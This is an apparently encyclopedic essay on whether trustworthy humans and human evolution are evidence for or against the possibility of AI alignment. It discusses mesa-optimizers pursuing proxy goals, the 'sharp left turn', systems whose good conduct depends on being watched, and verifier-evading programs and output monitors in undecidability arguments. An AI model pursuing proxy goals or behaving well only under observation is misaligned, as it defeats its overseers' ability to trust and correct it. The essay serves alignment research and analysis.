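# Humans and evolution as existence proofs for or against the possibility of alignment

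## The two arguments and the terms they use

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems whose aims and conduct reliably serve a chosen target, such as their users' interests. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, and some deny that it can be solved. The dispute is mostly about systems more capable than any that researchers can examine today, so both camps look for evidence in humans, a general intelligence that everybody can examine. (A general intelligence can learn and solve problems in many unrelated fields, unlike a chess program.) Some offer trustworthy people as an existence proof, meaning a single real example that refutes the claim that no such thing can exist. Others see a warning in how evolution produced humans.

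The argument from trustworthy people, or trust argument for short, runs as follows:

1. Humans are general intelligences.
2. Some humans reliably act for the good of others.
3. So a general intelligence that reliably acts for the good of others is possible.

The argument from evolution, or fitness argument, starts from the same species:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds by one standard, success in passing on genes.
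2. Humans do not aim at passing on their genes. They want food, company, sex, status and much else.
3. So shaping a mind by a standard need not yield a mind that wants what the standard rewards.

These conclusions are compatible because one is about what can exist and the other is about what a method of making minds will reliably produce. The two camps disagree partly because people use words such as "aligned" and "solvable" in several senses.

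### Aligned with what?

"Aligned", like "taller", is a relative term. An agent is aligned when its aims and conduct reliably serve a stated target, so nobody can judge whether it is aligned until someone states the target. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that the usual definition, on which an AI system is aligned if it acts in accordance with human intentions or values, leaves open whose values count. LaCroix holds that anyone who calls a system aligned must also say for whom, to what degree and by what standard. LaCroix borrows from economics the idea of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. When there are several principals, a system can serve one group faithfully at the expense of another. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Korinek and Balwit make a similar distinction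 between direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, and social alignment, with the good of the wider society it affects.

Even an AI with a single principal could be aligned to several different things. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists five, taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict in ordinary life. If a patient demands antibiotics for a cold, even a well-meaning doctor cannot both follow the instruction and serve the patient's interest in good health.

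Definitions of alignment also differ on which part of the agent has to match the target. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers who seem to disagree about the right target often disagree about what they are trying to align. One common usage counts a language model as aligned if its observable behaviour is what its users or developers want. That usage would also cover a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because the customers count it. The definition above is stricter, because conduct that depends on being watched may stop when no one is watching.

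Results alone don't show whether a system is aligned. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none, and that almost any bad outcome looks "unintended" afterwards if nobody specified the intention beforehand.

The trust argument is about alignment with other people's interests, while the fitness argument is about alignment with genetic success, the standard by which natural selection shaped our ancestors. A couple who raise adopted children and have no biological children may be very well aligned with those children's interests and badly aligned with genetic success, so "humans are aligned" and "humans are misaligned" can both be true of them.

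### Impossible, not by default, or too hard in time

People who say that alignment "can't be solved" may mean any of three things, and evidence about one may be useless for the others.

They may mean that alignment is impossible, either because no aligned system of the relevant kind could exist or because no procedure could ever build one. The opposite claim is that alignment is solvable in principle, which requires only that at least one such system could exist and that some procedure could produce it, however many resources it needs.

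A much weaker claim is that alignment does not happen by default, so developers who build a capable system without taking special care over its aims should not expect those aims to turn out right. This could be true even if alignment is fairly easy for developers who do take care.

Finally, alignment may be practically intractable, which means possible but out of reach with the time, knowledge and coordination available. Whether this is true depends on how fast alignment research advances relative to AI capabilities, so the answer could change from one decade to the next.

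The best-known pessimists make the claims about defaults and time, but explicitly do not claim that alignment is impossible. *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems are not automatically nice, because intelligence can serve almost any goal. He also writes that nothing on the list is about impossibility in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work.

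Yudkowsky compares alignment research to the development of neural networks. For decades most networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, which passed training signals badly through many layers. Researchers later switched to a far simpler one, max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked much better. Yudkowsky expects the first dangerous AI systems to arrive while alignment research still relies on methods like the sigmoid, and he expects no second attempt after a fatal failure. His standard for success is low, since he would accept a powerful system that did its job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

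*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, limits its central thesis in a similar way. As *IABIED Book Review* quotes it, the prediction covers a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and based on anything like the present understanding of AI. MIRI has also called for a halt to AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem, which assumes that the problem can be solved.

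Großmann comes closer to claiming impossibility, and says "not solvable" in the title, but the paper's actual claim is narrower. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use these systems. Part of the support is a mathematical result that, for sufficiently expressive programs, no general procedure can decide in every case whether a program has a given alignment property. Großmann notes that such theorems concern the worst case, so a particular system could still be easy to check. Some systems may also be aligned even if nobody can certify every system.

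The trust argument is a reply to the claim that alignment is impossible. The fitness argument, as stated above, supports the claim about defaults. Neither argument includes a deadline, so anyone who wants to conclude that alignment will or will not arrive in time needs further premises.

### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection requires only that organisms differ, that they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. A trait generally becomes more common when the organisms that have it leave more offspring than the population average (Rubin, *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, 2024). Over many generations, this process produces eyes, wings and brains without anyone planning them. Writers on this subject often say that evolution "tried" to make humans reproduce. The blogger dynomight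 explains in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that this is shorthand for the fact that an organism either makes more copies of its genes or doesn't, and the genes that get copied have further chances to be copied again.

Counting only an organism's own offspring sometimes gives the wrong measure of its fitness. A worker honeybee has no young and spends her life feeding her mother's. The genes behind this behaviour can still spread, because the relatives she feeds tend to carry them too. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced a measure that accounts for this, called inclusive fitness. It is the number of an organism's own offspring, minus those it owes to help from others, plus the extra offspring it helps others to have, each multiplied by the organism's relatedness to the individual it helped. If a bird raises three chicks, one of them only thanks to a neighbour, and helps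 that neighbour to raise one extra chick, her inclusive fitness is 2 + *r* × 1, where *r* is her relatedness to the neighbour. If the neighbour is her full sister, *r* is 1/2 and the total is 2.5.

Rubin warns that relatedness is the chance that two organisms share a gene compared with the rest of the population, not simply the chance that they share it. The comparison matters because help spreads a gene only if it reaches carriers more often than it reaches everyone else. One way to write relatedness is as the chance that the other organism has the trait given that you have it, minus the chance that it has the trait given that you do not.

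In the simplest case for full siblings, each organism carries one copy of the gene, drawn at random from one of two unrelated parents. Suppose 40% of the population are helpers. Two siblings get their copies from the same parent half the time and from different parents the other half. A helper's sibling is therefore a helper with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, while a non-helper's sibling is a helper with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The difference is 0.5, regardless of what share of the population are helpers.

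Hamilton's rule uses this number to predict when selection will favour a costly act of help:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own, and her full sister raises three more as a result. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the *c* of 1, so the tendency to help spreads. If the sister raises only one more, *rb* is 0.5 and the tendency dies out. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Either trade would be exactly even, because *r* is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for first cousins.

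All of this describes what spreads. Rubin stresses that when biologists call a bee or a bird altruistic, they imply nothing about morality or intention, and the bird does not calculate *rb*. The second premise of the fitness argument, by contrast, is about what people want. Someone can have a large family, and therefore high inclusive fitness, without ever having aimed for that fitness.

### Outer process, proxy and inner alignment

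A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. Developers choose a score, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text, and run the network on examples. The algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would improve the score, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training may score whole answers or finished tasks. Developers do not directly design the network's internal workings, which are whatever these adjustments produce.

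An outer process is one that shapes an agent by selecting or adjusting it, as training and natural selection do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls it the base optimizer, and distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which people have refined to keep water in the bottle but which pursues nothing itself. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may contain its own search that evaluates possible plans against an internal objective. In the second case there are two objectives, the score used in training and the one inside the network. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix that Hubinger described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the opposite of "meta".

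The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing, as in a thought experiment from Hubinger and colleagues. Developers train an agent to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. The door is red in every training maze, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same score throughout training. If the agent is then placed in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the door or to a red object. If it goes to a red object, it may get there with great skill, because its ability to navigate has carried over to the new maze even though its goal is the wrong one.

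Redness in this example is a proxy, meaning something that accompanied the rewarded result during shaping and that the agent comes to want for its own sake. The standard human example is sweetness. The sweet things our ancestors ate were mostly nourishing, and people now enjoy sweet drinks that contain no nourishment. dynomight gives the example of a friend who buys a grapefruit or starts a weekly board game night. If asked why, she will mention hunger or fun and is unlikely to mention her genes.

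Inner alignment is the match between what the outer process rewards and what the resulting agent pursues. Outer alignment is the match between the reward and what the designers intended. If developers want an agent to leave a building but reward it for touching doors, outer alignment has failed, though inner alignment has succeeded if the agent pursues touching doors. Natural selection had no designer, so only inner alignment applies to the human case. The fitness argument is that it failed there. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution and the human brain to illustrate such a failure, but they say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny.

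## What one example can prove about possibility

The claim that no general intelligence can be aligned with anyone else's interests covers every possible mind, so one aligned mind would refute it. The opposite claim, that an aligned mind is possible, is consistent with any number of misaligned ones. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky's version of this point, which is that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is generalizing over every possible mind, "including human beings, who are also minds, some of whom are nice".

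Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, supports the same asymmetry with a counting argument. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. Each one is a chance for "every design has property P" to be false and for "some design has P" to be true. This is only suggestive, because even a huge collection may contain nothing with P (there are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them is odd). An actual example is much better evidence that a design with P is possible than a large number of untried designs.

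A failure, unlike a success, doesn't settle whether something is possible. Inventors crashed flying machines for centuries, but each crash showed only that one machine did not fly, and birds had already shown that something heavier than air could. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) recount in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison to argue that human intelligence shows artificial intelligence to be achievable. A long run of crashes is a good reason to expect the next machine to crash too, but a proof of impossibility needs a reason that covers every case. Conservation of energy is such a reason for perpetual motion machines, because it rules out even the designs nobody has drawn yet. Evolution's failure to make humans want genetic success is a single failure by one process with one target, so it does not prove that alignment is impossible.

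An existence proof provides little evidence about cases very different from its example. A sparrow shows that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but it doesn't show that a machine can carry four hundred passengers across an ocean. Engineers had to establish that separately. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* pictures all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much from one another. A human example can therefore refute the claim that no mind has a given property, but it provides little evidence about the other minds on the map.

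### What has to carry over from humans

How much a trustworthy person proves about an AI system depends on how similar the two are in the ways that matter for trust. There seem to be at least six such ways.

| Feature | Trustworthy humans | The AI systems in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Usually the interests of a few particular people | Often many users, or humanity as a whole |
| Ability relative to those served | Usually about equal | Possibly far greater |
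| Origin | Natural selection and upbringing | Deliberate training towards a chosen target |
| Reliability | High in the best cases, never perfect | Extremely high, if one failure could be fatal |
| Number of copies | One | Perhaps millions |
| Power held | Limited, and usually subject to checks | Possibly too great for anyone to check |

Humans partly have the first feature, since some of them serve other people's interests, though rarely everyone's. They are also somewhat reliable. They mostly lack the other four, except in special cases such as parents, who are far more capable than their small children, and rulers, who hold great power.

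Origin matters because "solvable in principle" means that an aligned system can be built as well as that one can exist. Trustworthy people show that aligned minds of human ability can exist. They also go some way towards showing that such minds can be built, because a physical process produced them and somebody with enough resources could in principle repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation the crudest repetition would take. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10^25. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and to finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10^16. Shulman and Bostrom thought shortcuts might save many orders of magnitude, but could not say how many. Even the highest estimate is compatible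 with building such minds in principle, because the definition of "in principle" sets no limit on resources.

Trustworthy people show that a process can produce trustworthy minds. But nobody chose kindness as a target before human evolution began, so these people don't show that anyone can choose a target in advance and reliably hit it, as AI developers need to do.

We have to consider reliability together with the number of copies. Großmann argues that even a tiny failure rate adds up to many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that a system that replicates can pass one failure on to many others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very honest accountant steals once in every 10,000 times she is tempted. If she is tempted a hundred times a year, she steals about once a century. If a million copies of an equally honest AI accountant each face a hundred temptations a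 day, they steal about 10,000 times a day. The copies also have the same weaknesses, so an unusual situation that corrupts one may corrupt all of them at once, which seldom happens with human accountants because they differ enough from one another.

Because of these differences, the trust argument refutes only the claim that no general intelligence can be aligned. It leaves open whether any mind far more capable than its overseers can be aligned.

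### One species, two targets

The trust argument and the fitness argument use different targets, so a person can meet either, both or neither. Devoted adoptive parents with no biological children meet the trust target but not the fitness target. A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm does very well by the standard of natural selection but betrays every patient he treats this way. A devoted mother of eight may meet both targets, and a childless swindler meets neither.

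Pointing to contraception is therefore no answer to someone who has pointed to the adoptive parents. There is even some reason to expect the two to pull apart. A person who really aimed at inclusive fitness would help a stranger only when the help paid off in copies of genes, and would be a poor choice to look after a stranger's money. Humans can be good trustees partly because natural selection did not give them its own standard as a goal. (Whether it failed even by that standard is a separate dispute. The blogger Jacob Cannell thinks it succeeded.)

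A critic may object that the trust argument is empty. Human values are whatever humans value, so of course humans are aligned with them, just as an archer who paints the target around the arrow always hits it. A formal definition that Yampolskiy quotes from Worley helps to test this. Agent *A* is aligned with agent *H* over a set of choices *X* if, for all *x* and *y* in *X*,

*U*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) implies *U*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*)

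Here *U* is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. The condition is that whenever *H* likes *y* at least as much as *x*, *A* does too. If *A* and *H* are the same person, this holds automatically and the critic is right. If *A* is a guardian managing an orphan's inheritance and *H* is the orphan, the condition can fail, and courts hear cases in which it did. So "Some guardians manage the money as the orphan would wish" is a factual claim that could have been false.

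The objection still has some force. People developed their ideas of decent conduct by living with other people, so it isn't surprising that humans can meet those standards. A guardian and an orphan also share a body plan, a set of emotions and usually a culture, which makes the orphan's interests easy to guess. An AI system may have none of these advantages. The trust argument still proves that alignment between two minds is possible, but it gives less reason to expect alignment between very different kinds of minds.

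### A worked example

Bayes' rule can show how much each argument should change a person's beliefs. You start with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.1 to alignment being impossible for any general intelligence, 0.2 to its being impossible only for minds far more capable than their overseers, and 0.7 to its being possible even for those minds. She then observes some trustworthy humans. She could not have observed this if the first hypothesis were true, so its probability drops to zero. The observation is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 2 to 7 and rise to about 0.22 (0.2/0.9) and 0.78 (0.7/0.9).

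Next she learns that natural selection produced minds that do not aim at genetic success. She might give this outcome a probability of 0.90 if very capable minds cannot be aligned and 0.85 if they can. Multiplying by her previous probabilities for the two cases gives 0.22 × 0.90 = 0.20 and 0.78 × 0.85 = 0.66, which rescale to about 0.23 and 0.77.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After observing trustworthy humans | After learning of evolution's failure |
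|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for any general intelligence | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible only for minds far abler than their overseers | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Possible even for those minds | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Evolution's failure barely changes the odds between the two surviving hypotheses, because both predict it. Natural selection has no foresight, and our ancestors had no concept of genes that they could have cared about, so it would probably have failed whether or not a careful designer could succeed. For the two hypotheses to become equally probable, evolution's failure would have to be 3.5 times as probable if very able minds cannot be aligned as it would be if they can. Anyone who believes that would need to explain why a blind process would have been likely to succeed if alignment is possible.

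The zero in the table assumes that the humans are trustworthy. A sceptic might suspect that they only seem trustworthy because somebody is always watching, and might put the probability of their seeming so at 0.2 even if alignment were impossible for everyone. The probability that alignment is impossible for everyone then falls from 0.1 to about 0.02 instead of to zero. How much of the sceptic's doubt is justified depends on how people behave when nobody is watching, which is a question for psychology rather than logic.

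The fitness argument affects beliefs about what usually happens much more than beliefs about what is possible. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that shaping a mind by a standard usually produces a mind that wants something else. Suppose also that a mismatch in the human case had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Learning of the mismatch then raises her probability for the claim to 0.75. Applying that result to AI also requires assuming that natural selection and training are alike in the relevant ways.

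### What observers were bound to find

Some facts are poor evidence because nobody could have observed anything else. Shulman and Bostrom examine this problem, called an observation selection effect, in arguments that since blind evolution created human intelligence, human engineers can probably create human-level AI. They compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where this takes so much luck that only one planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every evolved civilization that looks into its past will find that evolution produced it.

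This weakens the inference from "it happened here" to "it happens easily", but not the inference to "it is possible", since something that happens on one planet in 10^1000 is still possible. It therefore doesn't undermine the trust argument as an argument about possibility, but anyone who uses human trustworthiness to show that alignment is easy has to account for the selection effect.

The strength of the effect depends on an unresolved dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed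 heads and had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as probable as heads before you see your room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

Under the self-indication assumption, someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that intelligence evolves easily or only by extreme luck should end up thinking the first about 10^1000 times as probable, because it would produce about that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved does not favour either possibility.

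Despite the selection effect, anything that observers were not bound to find can still count as evidence. Octopuses have good memories and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our existence did not require octopuses to become clever, so their cleverness suggests that at least some steps towards intelligence are not extremely hard. The inference is imperfect, because octopus brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human ability. The common ancestor also had a nervous system, which may have been the difficult part to evolve.

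The same reasoning applies to trust. Human children are helpless for years, so a species with childhoods like ours and no parental devotion would have died out. Intelligent observers who grow up this way will therefore find devoted parents in their ancestry, even if such devotion is very rare among possible minds. Honesty towards strangers one will never meet again is better evidence in this respect, because our ancestors could plausibly have survived with less of it.

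Cannell also notes that if the growth of the human brain had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival tells us little about how often such disasters happen. Cannell therefore looks for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival, such as the ruins of other species that became intelligent and died out, and takes the absence of such ruins as a sign that the failure is uncommon. But we would also find no ruins if no other species on Earth had ever become intelligent enough to build anything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that there is no known case of robustly human-level ability evolving a second time, so this explanation is at least as good.

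### Arguments that alignment is impossible

In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky distinguishes two uses of "impossible". One means that somebody has a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that." Several authors claim to have an argument of the first kind. We can test each argument by replacing the AI system with a person and checking whether the same steps would show that no human can be trusted. Some humans can be trusted, so if they would, some step between the premises and "no aligned general intelligence can exist" must be wrong, even if the theorem at the centre of the argument is correct.

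Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four can guarantee both safety and human control.

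Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. Suppose you give an AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow your order. Any soldier or nurse would be equally unable to follow this order. The paradox proves that no agent can carry out every possible order, but it has no bearing on whether an agent can be trusted. Yampolskiy himself says that a machine that precisely follows orders is not a desirable goal.

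His argument against delegated control is that a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values differed from ours, and that as long as they differ, we are neither in control nor safe. By the same reasoning, nobody would be safe with a doctor whose values differ from their own. A small child with a good guardian is not in control but can still be safe, because protecting the child's interests is a different goal from giving the child control.

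Yampolskiy also requires safety and control with 100% certainty. No human meets that standard, yet people trust one another. He replies that partial safety is worthless when a failure could end humanity. This reply depends on the system having great power, one of the features that ordinary trustworthy people lack, so their example can't refute it. But it changes the conclusion to "nobody can be completely certain that a very powerful system is safe," which may well be true even if a safe one could exist.

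Another family of arguments starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. If alignment is such a property, the limit on general checking that Großmann describes follows.

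*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind the proof. Suppose somebody has written a perfect verifier, which reads the code of any AI system and classifies the system as aligned or misaligned. An adversary can then write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The program produces a forbidden output if the verifier classifies it as aligned, and behaves perfectly if the verifier classifies it as misaligned. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no perfect verifier can exist.

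Melo and colleagues emphasize the word "arbitrary". Nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but developers can instead build a system from components they have proved to be safe, combined only in ways that preserve the proof. They can also require that the system always halts, meaning that it finishes its computation in a limited number of steps. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle somebody could check every one. This takes about a million checks for 20 bits, but a thousand bits would require far more than any computer could do. A method that needs less computation is to have a second program check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one approved in advance. This also requires a system that halts, because the second program cannot check an output that never arrives. An AI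 agent that runs in a loop may never halt, so Melo and colleagues propose a built-in limit that eventually forces it to stop.

They acknowledge that a machine that halts is not necessarily aligned, and that somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want. But the reply does show that "nobody can build a system that passes a check" does not follow from "no algorithm can check every system".

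Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that checking one fixed machine isn't enough, because a general intelligence that can rewrite itself soon becomes a different machine. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through a change, and proves that no algorithm can determine, in general, whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe after its next modification. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor needs its own certificate. Only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting automatic certificates.

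This result applies to people as much as to machines, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation, and people change with experience. A brain is finite, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to it, but the same is true of every physical computer. No algorithm can tell a bride whether her husband will still be faithful in thirty years, but some husbands will be. That is consistent with the theorem, which limits what anyone can verify, not what can exist. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this distinction, saying that a system may be safe even when no proof of its safety is available within the chosen formal framework.

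Bolder papers make the same mistake. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, so a policy picked at random would have zero probability of being safe. But whole numbers also have measure zero on the number line, and they are easy to find. Training does not pick policies at random. The brains of kind people are also a vanishingly small share of the possible arrangements of neurons, and they were not picked at random either. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) classes AI debate as catastrophic because complex reasoning requires systems flexible enough to imitate almost any function. But juries also reason about complex matters, and courts use them without catastrophe.

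*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. People are unpredictable too, but a friend's honesty can be predictable even when their next joke may not be. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents limits on protecting information inside an AI system from extraction through prompts. Banks still employ clerks even though swindlers have long extracted secrets from them in much the same way.

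A few arguments pass the test because they depend on something that humans lack. Großmann's point about rare failures applies strongly to a million copies of a system but hardly at all to a single accountant. Another example is Yampolskiy's argument from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that the best and simplest regulator of any system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy concludes that if nobody can model a superintelligence, nobody can control it. People, by contrast, can model one another fairly well because they have similar brains.

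That conclusion may be right about control from outside, but it has less force against a system whose goal is to help. Patients are often safe with surgeons whose thinking they could not follow. Yampolskiy quotes a similar reply from the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. They grant that a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible to control if it is trying to escape. But they write that designers decide the system's goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a system whose only goal is to help. The fitness argument gives reason to doubt that designers can decide those goals.

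## Whether evolution failed to align humans

The fitness argument began outside AI research, as a dispute among people who study human behaviour. In the 1970s and 1980s, many anthropologists and biologists explained customs by counting offspring. If Tibetan brothers who shared a wife left more descendants than brothers who married separately, they took this as a Darwinian explanation of the custom. Much of this work rested on the assumption that people try, consciously or not, to leave as many descendants as their circumstances allow.

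Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that natural selection builds mechanisms, such as a taste for sugar, that keep working whether or not they still help anyone reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, traced the assumption that organisms pursue fitness to a confusion between two levels. The feedback that spreads useful genes resembles the pursuit of a goal, and some parts of the brain do pursue goals, so people assume the two goals are the same. But a woman today has a sweet tooth because of what sugar did for her ancestors, not because of what it does for her. Evolutionary psychologists now sum this up by calling organisms adaptation executors rather than fitness maximizers.

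Yudkowsky brought the idea to AI in a series of essays in 2007. One of them, *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why natural selection, which promotes genes for a single reason, did not produce creatures with a single desire. Such creatures would have sex only to conceive. They would eat because they had worked out that food was necessary, and they would lose interest in sweets as soon as sweets did more harm than good. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and would then kill herself.

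Yudkowsky's answer is that brains that learn from rewards existed for millions of years before brains that could plan far ahead. No early animal could work out that eating sugary food in autumn would help it breed in spring, but its brain could register that the food tasted good. When planning brains evolved, they planned how to get the pleasures that were already there. Rebuilding the brain around one abstract goal would have taken many changes at once, and selection works by small steps. Yudkowsky supposes that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce pure fitness seekers.

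Hubinger and colleagues stated the idea in general terms in 2019, using evolution as one example of how an outer process can produce a mind that pursues a proxy. In 2022 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, added a claim about timing. Our ancestors' desires led to plenty of surviving children as long as they lived roughly as their own ancestors had. Human ability then spread to farming, chemistry and rocketry, and with better tools the same desires led people to invent condoms. Soares expects a similar change in AI, which he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities carry over to a wide range of new problems but its good behaviour does not.

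Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book uses the argument to support its thesis that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes it. Someone who watched early humans, and knew that selection favoured those who ate energy-rich food, might have guessed that their descendants would most enjoy bear fat with honey and salt. Hardly anyone would have guessed ice cream, the book's example. The book claims that a trained mind may likewise want something other than what its training rewarded, and that developers will not be able to predict what it wants instead. An online supplement extends the reasoning to kindness, which it treats as a contingent result of how our ancestors lived.

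### "Need not want" and "cannot want"

All these writers hold that a mind shaped for a goal need not want that goal, and a few hold that it cannot. Symons writes that the mind "cannot, even in theory, be a generalized fitness maximizer", a view he takes from a 1987 chapter that later became Cosmides and Tooby's *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior* (1995). He compares a brain whose only rule was to maximize offspring with a chess program whose only rule was "win", since neither rule specifies what to do next.

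The comparison shows less than it seems to. A program containing only the rule "win" could not choose a move, but one that also had a way to search for moves could choose very good ones. Google DeepMind trained its game-playing program AlphaZero with no reward except the result of each game. By the same reasoning, a mind could aim at fitness if it also knew a great deal about food, disease and courtship. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky also calls the pure fitness seeker possible "in principle" and attributes its absence to evolution's clumsiness.

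A comment under Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) distinguishes two claims. The first is that a learning algorithm that rewards X will not necessarily produce a model that explicitly desires X. Evolution is an example, since most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, and many who have don't donate eggs or sperm. The second is that such an algorithm cannot produce a model that desires X. The commenter thinks that almost everybody except Yampolskiy rejects this second claim, including Soares, and that evolution refutes it, because among billions of people somebody has almost certainly read about inclusive fitness and set out to maximize it.

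Cannell doubts that humans even illustrate Claim 1. Cannell thinks an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had a term for it. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares, points to people today who choose a partner purely for health and parenting ability, or who give up a career that would leave no room for a family.

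Soares has a test for telling such people from real fitness maximizers. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates where to find safety and plenty of food, more reliably than your feelings do. The offer also compensates for any loss of attractiveness to partners. A fitness maximizer would accept at once. It would also agree to die if a machine built from its atoms would then spread its genes as efficiently as possible. Most devoted parents would refuse both offers, and would still love their children if the children somehow moved to bodies without DNA. So the Sumerian father probably wanted something that usually accompanies fitness, not fitness itself.

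That leaves Claim 2 with few counterexamples, but one is enough to refute it. The person who reads a biology book and makes inclusive fitness their life's purpose has a brain that natural selection produced and wants what natural selection promotes.

### Children, grandchildren and donated sperm

Birth rates are one measure of how far people's behaviour departs from fitness. The United Nations' 2024 population estimates put world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. Ignorance doesn't explain low fertility. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies know they could have many more children, because they know of couples of ordinary means with large families, but few choose to copy them.

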